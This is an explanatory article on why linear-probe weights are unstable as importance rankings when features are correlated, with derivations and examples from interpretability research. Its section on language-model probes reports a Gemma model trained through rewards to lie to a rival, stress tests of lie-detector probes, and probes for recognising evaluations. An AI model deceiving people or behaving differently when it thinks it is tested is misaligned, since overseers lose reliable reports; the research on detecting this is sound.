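# Reading linear probe weights as feature importance when the features are correlated

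## Linear probes, their weights and correlated features

A linear probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear or logistic regression, that links a neural network's internal activity to a labelled property of its input. Researchers fit probes to find out whether, and where, a network carries information about grammar, tone or the identity of a speaker. Each fit yields an accuracy and a weight for each variable in the regression. In many studies, researchers rank the variables' importance by the size of their weights. When the variables are correlated, this ranking can change a great deal from one dataset to the next while the accuracy barely changes.

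### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. The entries of this vector are its *coordinates*. An activation in Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, has 4,096 coordinates.

Some coordinates are more worth examining individually than others. Each layer's feedforward block applies a nonlinear function separately to each of its entries, which researchers call neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, argue that this step makes a single neuron more likely to mean something on its own. The residual stream, the main vector that runs from layer to layer, undergoes no such step, so there is little reason to expect its coordinates to line up with anything a person would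 recognize, although ranking them one by one assumes that they do.

A *feature* is a labelled property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, the language of a passage, or how polite a message is. Gurnee and colleagues say the property should be one that most people would recognize, and they acknowledge that the field has no settled definition of the term.

To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the network, records the activations and regresses the labels on them. The network stays frozen throughout, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the probe does not interact with it. The usual test of a probe is its accuracy on held-out texts.

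A *decoding probe* predicts a feature from activations, and this is what most people mean by "probe". *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses *encoding probe* for the reverse, a regression that predicts activations from a set of labelled features. In both cases, the regression's inputs are the *predictors* and the variable it predicts is the *target*. Correlation among predictors has different consequences from correlation among targets.

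### Fitting the weights

A linear probe predicts its target as a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

Least squares picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible over the examples at hand. If the researcher first subtracts the mean from every variable, the constant drops out and the weights have a closed formula:

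$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

$X$ is a table with one row per example and one column per predictor, and $y$ is the column of target values. $X^\top y$ measures how each predictor covaries with the target, and $X^\top X$ measures how the predictors covary with one another. With a single predictor, the formula reduces to a covariance divided by a variance. With several correlated predictors, each weight depends on all of them, so adding or dropping one can change the weights of the rest.

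The inverse exists only if no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many examples as predictors. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. They used 8,000 prompts, about twice the number of coordinates, to make the least-squares solution unique.

For a yes-or-no target, researchers usually fit a logistic probe. It puts the same weighted sum $s$ through the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns any number into a probability. No closed formula gives the weights, so a computer searches for the ones that make the observed labels most probable. A weight then measures a change in the log-odds of "yes" rather than in the target itself.

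### Putting weights on one scale

In *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, Salih and Wang (2024) give the textbook interpretation of a weight, which is the change in the prediction when one predictor rises by one unit and all the others stay constant. The size of a weight therefore depends on the predictor's unit, so a length in metres gets a weight a thousand times larger than the same length in millimetres.

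The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* gives an example from outside AI. It fits a linear model to the logarithm of hourly wages for 534 people in a 1985 survey. The raw weight is −0.117 for not belonging to a union, 0.055 for a year of education, 0.035 for a year of work experience and −0.031 for a year of age. These weights aren't directly comparable, because union status only runs from 0 to 1, while ages in the survey run from 18 to 64. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its variable gives roughly 0.43 for experience, −0.36 for age, 0.14 for education and −0.05 for union status, so union status goes from the largest of the four in magnitude to the smallest.

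The same correction can happen before the fit. To *standardize* a predictor is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that one unit always means one standard deviation. In plain least squares this leaves every prediction unchanged, because $w x$ equals $(w s)(x/s)$ for any standard deviation $s$. It only changes the units of the weights. (If the probe also carries a penalty on large weights, standardizing changes the fit itself.)

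Activations need the correction as much as wages do. In the Llama-2-7B data of Emneby and colleagues, the direction in which activations vary most has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the direction of the probe that best steered the model's answer. A raw weight of 0.01 therefore describes a very different contribution to a prediction depending on which of these directions it applies to.

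A drawback of standardizing is that the weight then depends on how widely the predictor varies in the sample, so a corpus of business letters and a corpus of forum posts can give different weights to formality even if the underlying relation is the same. Salih and Wang add that comparing standardized weights is still imprecise when predictors are correlated. Each weight is interpreted with the other predictors held constant, but they rarely stay constant in data where predictors rise and fall together.

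### Reading a weight as importance

Once the weights are on one scale, researchers can rank features or coordinates by absolute weight, treating a larger weight as a sign of greater importance. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons in translation and language models this way. They trained a logistic probe to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, then sorted the neurons by absolute weight. They counted neurons as salient, starting from the top of the list, until these made up a chosen share of the total weight. They chose a linear probe because its weights could serve directly as a measure of importance.

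Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, give the intuition behind ranking neurons by probe weight, which combines two different claims: neurons with larger absolute weights should be more important for the task, or contain more relevant information about it.

Researchers still use such rankings, sometimes to support large conclusions. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons behind hallucination, the tendency of language models to give plausible but false answers. They measured how much each neuron contributed while a model answered trivia questions, then fitted a logistic probe to separate true answers from false ones. The probe had an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons", and these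 made up fewer than one in a thousand. Using these neurons, they detected hallucinated trivia answers in Mistral-7B with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for an equal number of random neurons.

Others rank the entries of a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a long list, and researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one idea. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) looked for the entries that mark a public comment at a Californian council meeting as civil. They standardized the entries "to ensure features are comparable", fitted an L1-penalized logistic probe and ranked the entries by absolute weight. They warned that such weights are biased and sensitive to the number of predictors, so they ordered the entries by their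 median rank over several fits. Some practitioners fit an elastic-net probe, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, to the same sort of dictionary and read its weights with less caution.

Weights are interpreted similarly when a regression predicts activations from labelled properties instead of properties from activations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) regresses a network's activations on all the known variables behind its input at once, and treats the coefficients as "encoding strengths".

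### Three meanings of importance

"Important" can mean that a variable helps the probe predict, that the activations contain the information, or that the network uses it. A weight comes from fitting the probe, so it bears most directly on the first of these. Even then, the weight depends on the other variables in the probe, the dataset and the regularization penalty.

Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe limited to a few neurons may leave out a neuron that matters, because another neuron is redundant with it in the dataset. A neuron's absence from the probe therefore doesn't mean it lacks the information. A probe can also be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to predict. Shen and colleagues give the example of a probe that recovers grammatical categories well. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so the probe may be picking up the identity of the word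 and getting the category as a by-product.

"Contain" can also refer either to how easily a feature can be read out or to how much of the activation it accounts for. In the speech model wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues decoded the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and speech sounds with 70.3%. Yet when they predicted the activations from labelled features, leaving out the phonetic features worsened the predictions more than leaving out the speaker.

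Learning what a network uses requires changing its activations and observing the output. Antverg and Belinkov tested three rankings of the neurons in a multilingual language model this way. They found that the information a probe can find overlaps with the information the model uses, but the two are not the same. A ranking that did well at picking a handful of neurons for a probe did poorly at picking neurons that, when altered, changed the model's word as intended.

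A probe that predicts well on new data may still rely on directions that the network doesn't use. The clearest example is a small transformer that predicts sequences from a simple random process. Emneby and colleagues probed it for the probabilities that an ideal predictor would have to track. On held-out sequences, the plain least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the error of a penalized probe. Yet steering the network along the least-squares probe's directions had virtually no effect on its output, while steering along the penalized probe's directions mostly worked. In their Llama-2-7B experiment, by contrast, the least-squares probe predicted held-out people worse than the penalized one, so an ordinary accuracy check would have revealed a problem in that case.

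### Two features, two fits

Suppose that raters score a collection of texts for politeness and formality, which tend to go together. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of work on rewriting text in another style, notes this link. Its example of a more polite rewording changes "You are wrong" to "I think you might be mistaken", which is arguably more formal too. Suppose also that both scores are standardized and that their correlation is $r = 0.9$.

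The target is a single number read from the network for each text, such as one coordinate of an activation. It depends on the two features as follows:

$$y = 0.3 \times \text{politeness} + 0.2 \times \text{formality} + \varepsilon$$

The error $\varepsilon$ represents everything else that affects the target. It has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to either feature. Politeness has the larger true weight. Together the two features account for about 19% of the target's variance, so a probe can detect a real relationship but can't predict the target closely.

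Now two researchers each draw 200 texts of their own and fit the same least-squares probe. They could easily get the weights in the lower two rows here:

| | Politeness | Formality | Expected squared error on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.000 |
| First researcher's fit | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.005 |
| Second researcher's fit | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.008 |

A probe that ignored both features and always guessed the average would have an expected squared error of 1.238. Compared with that baseline, the two fitted probes are equally accurate, and both are nearly as accurate as the true weights. Their predictions for new texts correlate at 0.95. But the first researcher would report that politeness matters nine times as much as formality, and the second would report that formality matters four times as much as politeness. A reader could not use the probes' accuracy to choose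 between these reports.

This also happens with real data. When scikit-learn refits the wage regression 25 times, each time on four fifths of the survey, some fits give experience a positive weight and age a negative one, and others do the reverse. This case is extreme because experience in this survey is almost exactly age minus years of schooling minus six.

The hallucination neurons are a less contrived example. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, using three sets of questions. The probes still detected hallucinations, though weakly on one set, but the selected neurons were much less stable. On average, two refits on resampled versions of the same data shared between 45% and 69% of the neurons that either had picked. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets, 19 had a correlation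 above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. The probes for general web questions and biomedical questions had no neurons in common, yet the web-question probe, applied unchanged to the biomedical answers, scored a hallucinated answer above a faithful one about 81% of the time.

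## Whether the correlated features are the probe's predictors or its targets

In the politeness and formality example, both features were predictors, and their correlation made the individual weights unstable. Most probes instead predict a label from activations. The correlation between politeness and formality then has little effect on the stability of the weights, but it changes the values they converge to, so a probe for politeness partly detects formality. Training on more examples fixes the instability in the first case, but it doesn't stop the politeness probe from detecting formality in the second.

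### An encoding probe has the labelled features as predictors

In an encoding probe, politeness and formality are two columns of $X$, and least squares can separate their effects only through texts in which they differ. At a correlation of 0.9 these differences are small, and each weight has about 5.3 times the variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated. This multiplier, the variance inflation factor, depends only on the predictors, so it is the same for every coordinate of the activation, however well the features predict that coordinate. A sample that overstates the weight of politeness also usually understates that of formality, as in the first researcher's fit.

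Encoding probes often have this problem because the properties people label are related. Shen and colleagues, for example, put grammatical labels and word vectors into one regression, although both depend on the word. They fitted it to about 180,000 rows for text models and 230,000 for speech models. With unlimited rows, least-squares weights would converge to their true values if the relation were linear and the regression included every relevant feature that correlates with the others.

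### A single decoding probe has the coordinates as predictors

A decoding probe for politeness in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 predictors, the activation coordinates, and one target. Formality is not a variable in the regression. The weights are unstable because the coordinates are highly correlated with each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance, below 100 for activations with 8,192 coordinates. Many coordinates are then nearly redundant given the others, so weight can shift among them with little effect on the predictions.

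That study also gives an idea of how much of a weight vector can be noise for this reason. It compared probes for truthfulness from different domains and asked how well each worked outside its own. The ordinary cosine similarity between two weight vectors explained 56% of the variation in this transfer. A version that takes the covariance of the activations into account explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

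$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' predictions, so the whole expression is their correlation.

### Several decoding probes for correlated features

Researchers seldom stop at one feature. Suppose they fit probes for politeness and formality to the same activations. The targets now form a table $Y$ with one column per feature, and least squares minimizes the squared errors summed over all the columns. Each weight affects only one column's errors, so the problem splits into separate regressions:

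$$\hat{W} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad \hat{w}_k = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y_k$$

The politeness probe comes out exactly the same whether or not formality is also a target. Given the activations, and assuming independent rows with equal error variance, its weights have the covariance matrix

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_k) = \sigma_k^2\,(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the part of feature $k$ that the activations cannot linearly predict. The formula has no term for the correlation between feature $k$ and any other target. It would be a mistake to compute a variance inflation factor of 5.3 from the correlation between politeness and formality and apply it to the weights of a decoding probe.

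Ridge regression with a fixed penalty splits up in the same way, and so do separate logistic probes. Joint methods, such as a classifier that divides probability among several classes or any method that penalizes overlap between probes, instead fit all their weights together.

Correlated targets do leave a mark on the *relation* between the probes:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{w}_k, \hat{w}_l) = \sigma_{kl}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

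Here $\sigma_{kl}$ is the covariance between the unpredicted parts of the two features. A text that is more polite than predicted from its activation is often also more formal than predicted, and such a text shifts both weight vectors in the same direction. A large weight on the same coordinate in both probes is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings. Fitting the probes to separate sets of texts avoids this shared error.

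### How correlated features mix in a probe's direction

Sampling error is only part of the resemblance between such probes. Suppose that the network represents politeness $z_1$ and formality $z_2$ along two separate directions:

$$h = a\,z_1 + b\,z_2 + e$$

Both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The vectors $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. The noise $e$ is unrelated to the features and has variance $s^2$ in every coordinate. It includes whatever else the network represents, so it need not be truly random.

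Write $A = [a\ \ b]$ and let $R$ be the correlation matrix of the two features. The activations have covariance $ARA^\top + s^2I$, and their covariance with the features is $AR$. With unlimited data, the least-squares probes are therefore the columns of

$$W = (ARA^\top + s^2I)^{-1}AR$$

Because $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $A^\top A = I$, and so $(ARA^\top + s^2I)A = A(R + s^2I)$. Multiplying both sides by the two inverses gives $(ARA^\top + s^2I)^{-1}A = A(R + s^2I)^{-1}$, and the probes simplify to

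$$W = A(R + s^2I)^{-1}R = A(s^2R^{-1} + I)^{-1}$$

Written out, the probe for politeness is

$$w_1 = \frac{(1 + s^2 - r^2)\,a + r s^2\,b}{(1+s^2)^2 - r^2}$$

The second term is the mixing. It disappears if the features are uncorrelated or if there is no noise, and otherwise the politeness probe puts weight on the formality direction:

| Correlation $r$ | Noise $s^2$ | Weight on $a$ | Weight on $b$ | Cosine between the two probes |
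|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

In the third row, the probes for politeness and formality are almost parallel although the network keeps the two features at right angles.

The fit is correct. Noise hides part of the politeness signal along $a$, and the mixed probe recovers some of it by using formality, which usually accompanies politeness. With $r = 0.9$ and $s^2 = 1$, a probe that uses $a$ alone has an expected squared error of 0.50, compared with 0.37 for the mixed probe. But this gain depends on the correlation. On new texts in which politeness and formality are unrelated, the mixed probe's error rises to 0.69, while the error of the probe along $a$ stays at 0.50.

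The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples, so with more texts of the same kind, the estimated weights would scatter less around 0.37 and 0.28 but would still mix the two features. Texts in which the features vary independently would remove the mixing, even with the same noise.

An encoding probe fitted to both features in the same data would converge to $a$ and $b$ themselves, but with the 5.3-fold inflation. The inflation is much smaller for the decoding probe. If one coordinate lies along $a$ and another along $b$, the two correlate at only $r/(1+s^2) = 0.45$, which gives an inflation factor of 1.25. Correlated features can destabilize a decoding probe only by making some of the coordinates, which are its predictors, correlate with each other.

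Perpendicular directions shorten the algebra, but the result holds without them. If $a$ and $b$ aren't perpendicular, $A^\top A$ replaces $I$ in the last expression for $W$. With little noise, the politeness probe is then perpendicular to $b$ instead of pointing along $a$, so it still doesn't respond to formality.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive the same two weights for a yes-or-no label and a second attribute that usually agrees with it in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Their classifier is fitted after whitening, which gives the activations equal variance in every direction and removes all correlation among coordinates. Mixing remains after whitening, so it is a separate problem from collinear predictors. In their simulation, the noise on the two features was small ($s^2 = 0.01$), and the whitened probe was nearly perfect on test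 data where the label and attribute were uncorrelated, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples.

They also found that whitening helped some probes on real data, where the usual penalty on large weights adds its own bias by favouring high-variance directions. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird correlates with the background, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. On a set of sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with the answer, it made no significant difference.

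### Language-model probes trained on correlated labels

The formula for $w_1$ applies even if no one has measured or thought of the second feature. For probes meant to detect deception, *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) names several candidates for that feature, including high-stakes vocabulary, role-play and negative sentiment.

A moderate correlation between labels is not a serious concern. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some of them to make two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, coincide more often. They trained probes on two small language models and measured how well each probe's output correlated with the true label on test sentences. Probe performance was steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and worsened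 beyond it. The two-feature model gives a curve of much the same shape. With $s^2 = 1$ and test data in which the features are unrelated, the probe's output correlates with its own feature at 0.71 when $r = 0$, at 0.68 when $r = 0.5$ and at 0.56 when $r = 0.9$.

Many probing datasets are far beyond that point, and some benchmarks depend on it. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a classifier trained on short biographies in which profession and gender coincide, and the classifier learns both. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the test then deletes the autoencoder entries most associated with gender and measures how much accuracy recovers on biographies in which the two attributes are independent.

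In other studies, the overlap arose accidentally from how people collected the data. Researchers have used probes to argue that language models can tell a test from ordinary use, but test questions usually have fixed templates and answer options, while ordinary requests are conversational. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose using Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained in the usual way, on 1,076 benchmark questions and as many chat requests of similar length, classified 94.5% of chat requests as "evaluation" once another model had rewritten them as benchmark questions. It classified none of the conversational test items as "evaluation". Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template.

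Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and classified all of the conversational test items correctly. The comparison somewhat favors this second probe, because its training data included other examples from all four sets, while the first probe's included examples from only two. The conversational test items were also stand-ins taken from the opening lines of dialogues in a comprehension benchmark, so a probe could recognize their source without detecting their purpose. The first probe's failure doesn't depend on either point.

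When two labels have a correlation of exactly 1, they give the same probe. The formula then puts equal weight on $a$ and $b$ for any amount of noise above zero, so cleaner activations no longer help. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this case "perfect aliasing" and studied it with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a truth probe trained on these conversations is also a probe for the prescribed answer.

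Jayabahu tested such probes on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned, through rewards, to lie to the rival every time. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 with rivals, a nearly perfect reversal. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be read from the model. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the two sets with equal numbers of examples. But a shortage of examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, so the identical labels are a much more likely cause of a score near zero.

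No one could have predicted from the ally conversations whether a probe would score high or low on rival conversations. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations under the same prompt, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

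Published lie detectors have similar faults. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception on data in which the truth conflicted with one of three things that usually accompany it: a likely answer, the belief of the character the model is playing, or obedience to instructions. In one example, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the true answer appeared in round brackets and a false one in square brackets. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. All nine probes were linear, and the earlier eight differed mainly in their training data.

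### Concept vectors trained on correlated labels

Researchers who work on image networks often keep only a probe's direction, which they call a concept vector. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined how much of such a vector comes from things that usually appear with the concept. For each of 148 objects, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, then collected images without the object that the probe had wrongly accepted. They trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples. Although its training images didn't include the object, the second probe detected it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probe. The two vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of that similarity follows from the selection, since the second probe was trained on images to which the first had given high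 scores. The 74% accuracy is harder to explain by selection, and it means that typical surroundings were enough for most of the ordinary probe's success.

Concept vectors can also be estimated by encoding regressions, which predict the activations from one label at a time. In the two-feature model this gives $a + rb$ for politeness, because the estimate includes part of the effect of formality, which is correlated with politeness. This is omitted-variable bias, and unlike the mixing in a decoding probe, it doesn't shrink when the noise does.

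Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fitted vectors of this kind to photographs of celebrities, where beards, moustaches and neckties all occur mostly in pictures of men. The vectors for these attributes pointed in similar directions. When they added the necktie vector inside an image generator, the sample faces gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. After they refitted all the vectors jointly with a penalty on overlap, the necktie appeared largely by itself. Too strong a penalty made the vectors much worse at separating images with an attribute from images without it. The method also assumes that the directions should be perpendicular, but a network may well represent beards and moustaches in overlapping ways.

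The angle between two concept vectors can't show why they are similar. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts from short stories. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the vectors for warmth and empathy had a cosine similarity of 0.943, compared with a median of 0.163 between warmth and the other concepts. To check for sampling noise, the researchers built each vector twice, from separate halves of the stories. In all three models they examined, the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. So warmth and empathy are close but reliably distinct, and more stories would not move them apart. The model may represent them in nearly the same way, or warm characters in the stories may usually also be empathetic.

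Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a certain artifact, the view through a microscope lens, so they knew that the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. They then inserted the artifact into the pictures they used for the probes. As the artifact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, its share of the total probe score over 18 concepts rose to as much as 12%.

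Rane and colleagues compared both directions of regression in simulations. They generated images from a known causal graph, trained networks on them and scored 30 concepts at a time using 500 images. Some concepts had no influence on the network but correlated with one that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that decoding probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold. The coefficients from a joint regression on all 30 concepts did not grow this way. But even at a correlation of 0, they assigned irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON, the method the paper proposes. Small samples probably account for much of this, since the best competing measure, which also comes from joint regression, needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy that ICON reached with 250.

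## How correlated predictors inflate the variance of a weight

When the two predictors, politeness and formality, correlate at 0.9, formality linearly explains 81% of the variance in politeness, and least squares estimates the weight of politeness from the other 19%. This inflates the variance of the weight by a factor of 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

### Each weight comes from a residualized predictor

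A *residualized predictor* is the part of a predictor that remains after subtracting what the other predictors linearly explain. To get it for politeness, regress politeness on all the other predictors in the probe and keep the errors, $\tilde{x}_1$. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which takes its name from three economists, the weight of politeness in the full regression is the same as in a regression of the target on $\tilde{x}_1$ alone:

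$$\hat{w}_1 = \frac{\tilde{x}_1^\top y}{\tilde{x}_1^\top \tilde{x}_1}$$

The proof is short. With all variables centred, the full fit splits the target into

$$y = \hat{w}_1x_1 + \hat{w}_2x_2 + \dots + \hat{w}_px_p + e$$

where $e$ is the column of prediction errors. Multiply both sides by $\tilde{x}_1^\top$. Least-squares errors are always uncorrelated with the predictors in the regression that produced them. The terms for $x_2$ to $x_p$ therefore vanish, because $\tilde{x}_1$ is the error from a regression on exactly those predictors. The term $\tilde{x}_1^\top e$ also vanishes, because $e$ is uncorrelated with every predictor and $\tilde{x}_1$ is a weighted sum of predictors. This leaves $\tilde{x}_1^\top y = \hat{w}_1\tilde{x}_1^\top x_1$. Since $x_1$ is the sum of $\tilde{x}_1$ and a part uncorrelated with it, $\tilde{x}_1^\top x_1$ equals $\tilde{x}_1^\top\tilde{x}_1$, and the formula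 follows. Residualizing the target too would give the same weight, so that step is optional, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out.

The theorem shows what "holding the other predictors constant" means. The weight of politeness describes how the target changes when a text is more polite than its formality would suggest. This residual politeness can relate to the target very differently from the raw politeness score. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, regressed the log-probability of a language model's answer on one predictor, the size of the activation along a sparse-autoencoder direction at the last token of the prompt. When they added more predictors, mostly the same measurement at other tokens, the weight of the original predictor changed sign in 108 of 361 cases. Some of these reversals may be sampling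 noise.

### The variance of one weight

Suppose that the true relation is linear, $y = Xw + \varepsilon$. The errors $\varepsilon$ have mean 0 whatever the values of the predictors, they all have variance $\sigma^2$, and they are independent across examples. Substituting this into the formula for $\hat{w}_1$ gives

$$\hat{w}_1 = w_1 + \frac{\tilde{x}_1^\top \varepsilon}{\tilde{x}_1^\top \tilde{x}_1}$$

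The second term is the estimation error. Its numerator is a sum of independent terms with total variance $\sigma^2\,\tilde{x}_1^\top\tilde{x}_1$, and dividing by the square of the denominator leaves $\sigma^2/\tilde{x}_1^\top\tilde{x}_1$. For a standardized predictor, $\tilde{x}_1^\top\tilde{x}_1 = n(1-R_1^2)$, where $R_1^2$ is the share of the predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. For any predictor $j$, then,

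$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_j \mid X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \times \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

The variance of a weight equals the variance it would have if its predictor were uncorrelated with the others, multiplied by the variance inflation factor (VIF). The standard error, the typical distance between the estimated weight and its true value, is therefore multiplied by the square root of the VIF.

This formula doesn't require normally distributed errors, but its other assumptions matter. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the assumption of a linear relation, with errors that average zero for every combination of predictor values, fails. The best-fitting line then depends on which predictor values the sample happens to include. This adds a second source of variance, so the formula gives only a lower bound on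 the total.

If the errors have unequal variances, $\sigma^2$ no longer factors out, and the weight's variance depends on whether the large errors fall on examples with a large residualized predictor. Robust standard errors handle this case. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) proves that the usual robust standard errors are the same whether computed from the full regression or the residualized one. The ordinary standard error needs a correction when computed from the residualized variables alone, because the software doesn't count the predictors already removed. For a probe with 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 examples, like the one Emneby and colleagues fitted, the uncorrected variance would be about half the correct value.

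Independence is the least realistic assumption for probes, whose rows often share a document or a template.

### The sum and the difference of two weights

With two standardized features, $R^2$ is the squared correlation $r^2$, so the VIF is $1/(1-r^2)$. If the error variance is 1, the two estimated weights have the covariance matrix

$$\frac{1}{n(1-r^2)}\begin{bmatrix}1 & -r\\ -r & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

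The errors in the two weights correlate at $-r$, so they tend to have opposite signs.

The eigenvectors of the features' correlation matrix explain why. An eigenvector is a direction in the space of predictors, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along it. Two features with positive correlation have one eigenvector along their sum, with eigenvalue $1+r$, and one along their difference, with eigenvalue $1-r$. Because the covariance of the weights is proportional to the inverse of the correlation matrix, the weight vector has variance $1/(n\lambda)$ along each eigenvector. It follows that

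$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_1+\hat{w}_2) = \frac{2}{(1+r)\,n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_1-\hat{w}_2) = \frac{2}{(1-r)\,n}$$

The table applies these formulas to 200 texts. Its last column gives the chance that the fitted weights are in the wrong order when the true weights are 0.3 for politeness and 0.2 for formality, as in the earlier example. This assumes the estimates are approximately normal.

| Correlation $r$ | VIF | Standard error of one weight | Standard error of the sum | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
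|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 46% |

As the correlation rises, the estimate of the total improves slightly, but the estimate of how it divides between the two features gets much worse. In the earlier example, both researchers found the true total, 0.50. The true difference was 0.10, but the first researcher found 0.40 and the second found −0.30. At $r = 0.9$ these errors are about 0.9 and 1.3 standard errors, so neither sample was unusual.

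Their predictions were still good because a prediction hardly depends on the split. It can be written as

$$\hat{w}_1x_1+\hat{w}_2x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{w}_1+\hat{w}_2)(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{w}_1-\hat{w}_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

At $r = 0.9$, the sum of the features has a variance of 3.8 and their difference has a variance of only 0.2. A large error in $\hat{w}_1-\hat{w}_2$ therefore usually has little effect on the probe's output, because it is multiplied by half the difference between the features, which is usually close to zero.

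The same holds for any number of predictors. An error of size $\delta_k$ along eigenvector $k$ adds $\lambda_k\delta_k^2$ to the expected squared error of the predictions. On average $\delta_k^2$ is $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_k)$, so the eigenvalue cancels and each direction adds $\sigma^2/n$. The expected total over $p$ predictors is $p\sigma^2/n$, however strongly they correlate. Sharma and colleagues call the directions with small eigenvalues "soft modes", by analogy with physical systems that can move a long way with little increase in energy.

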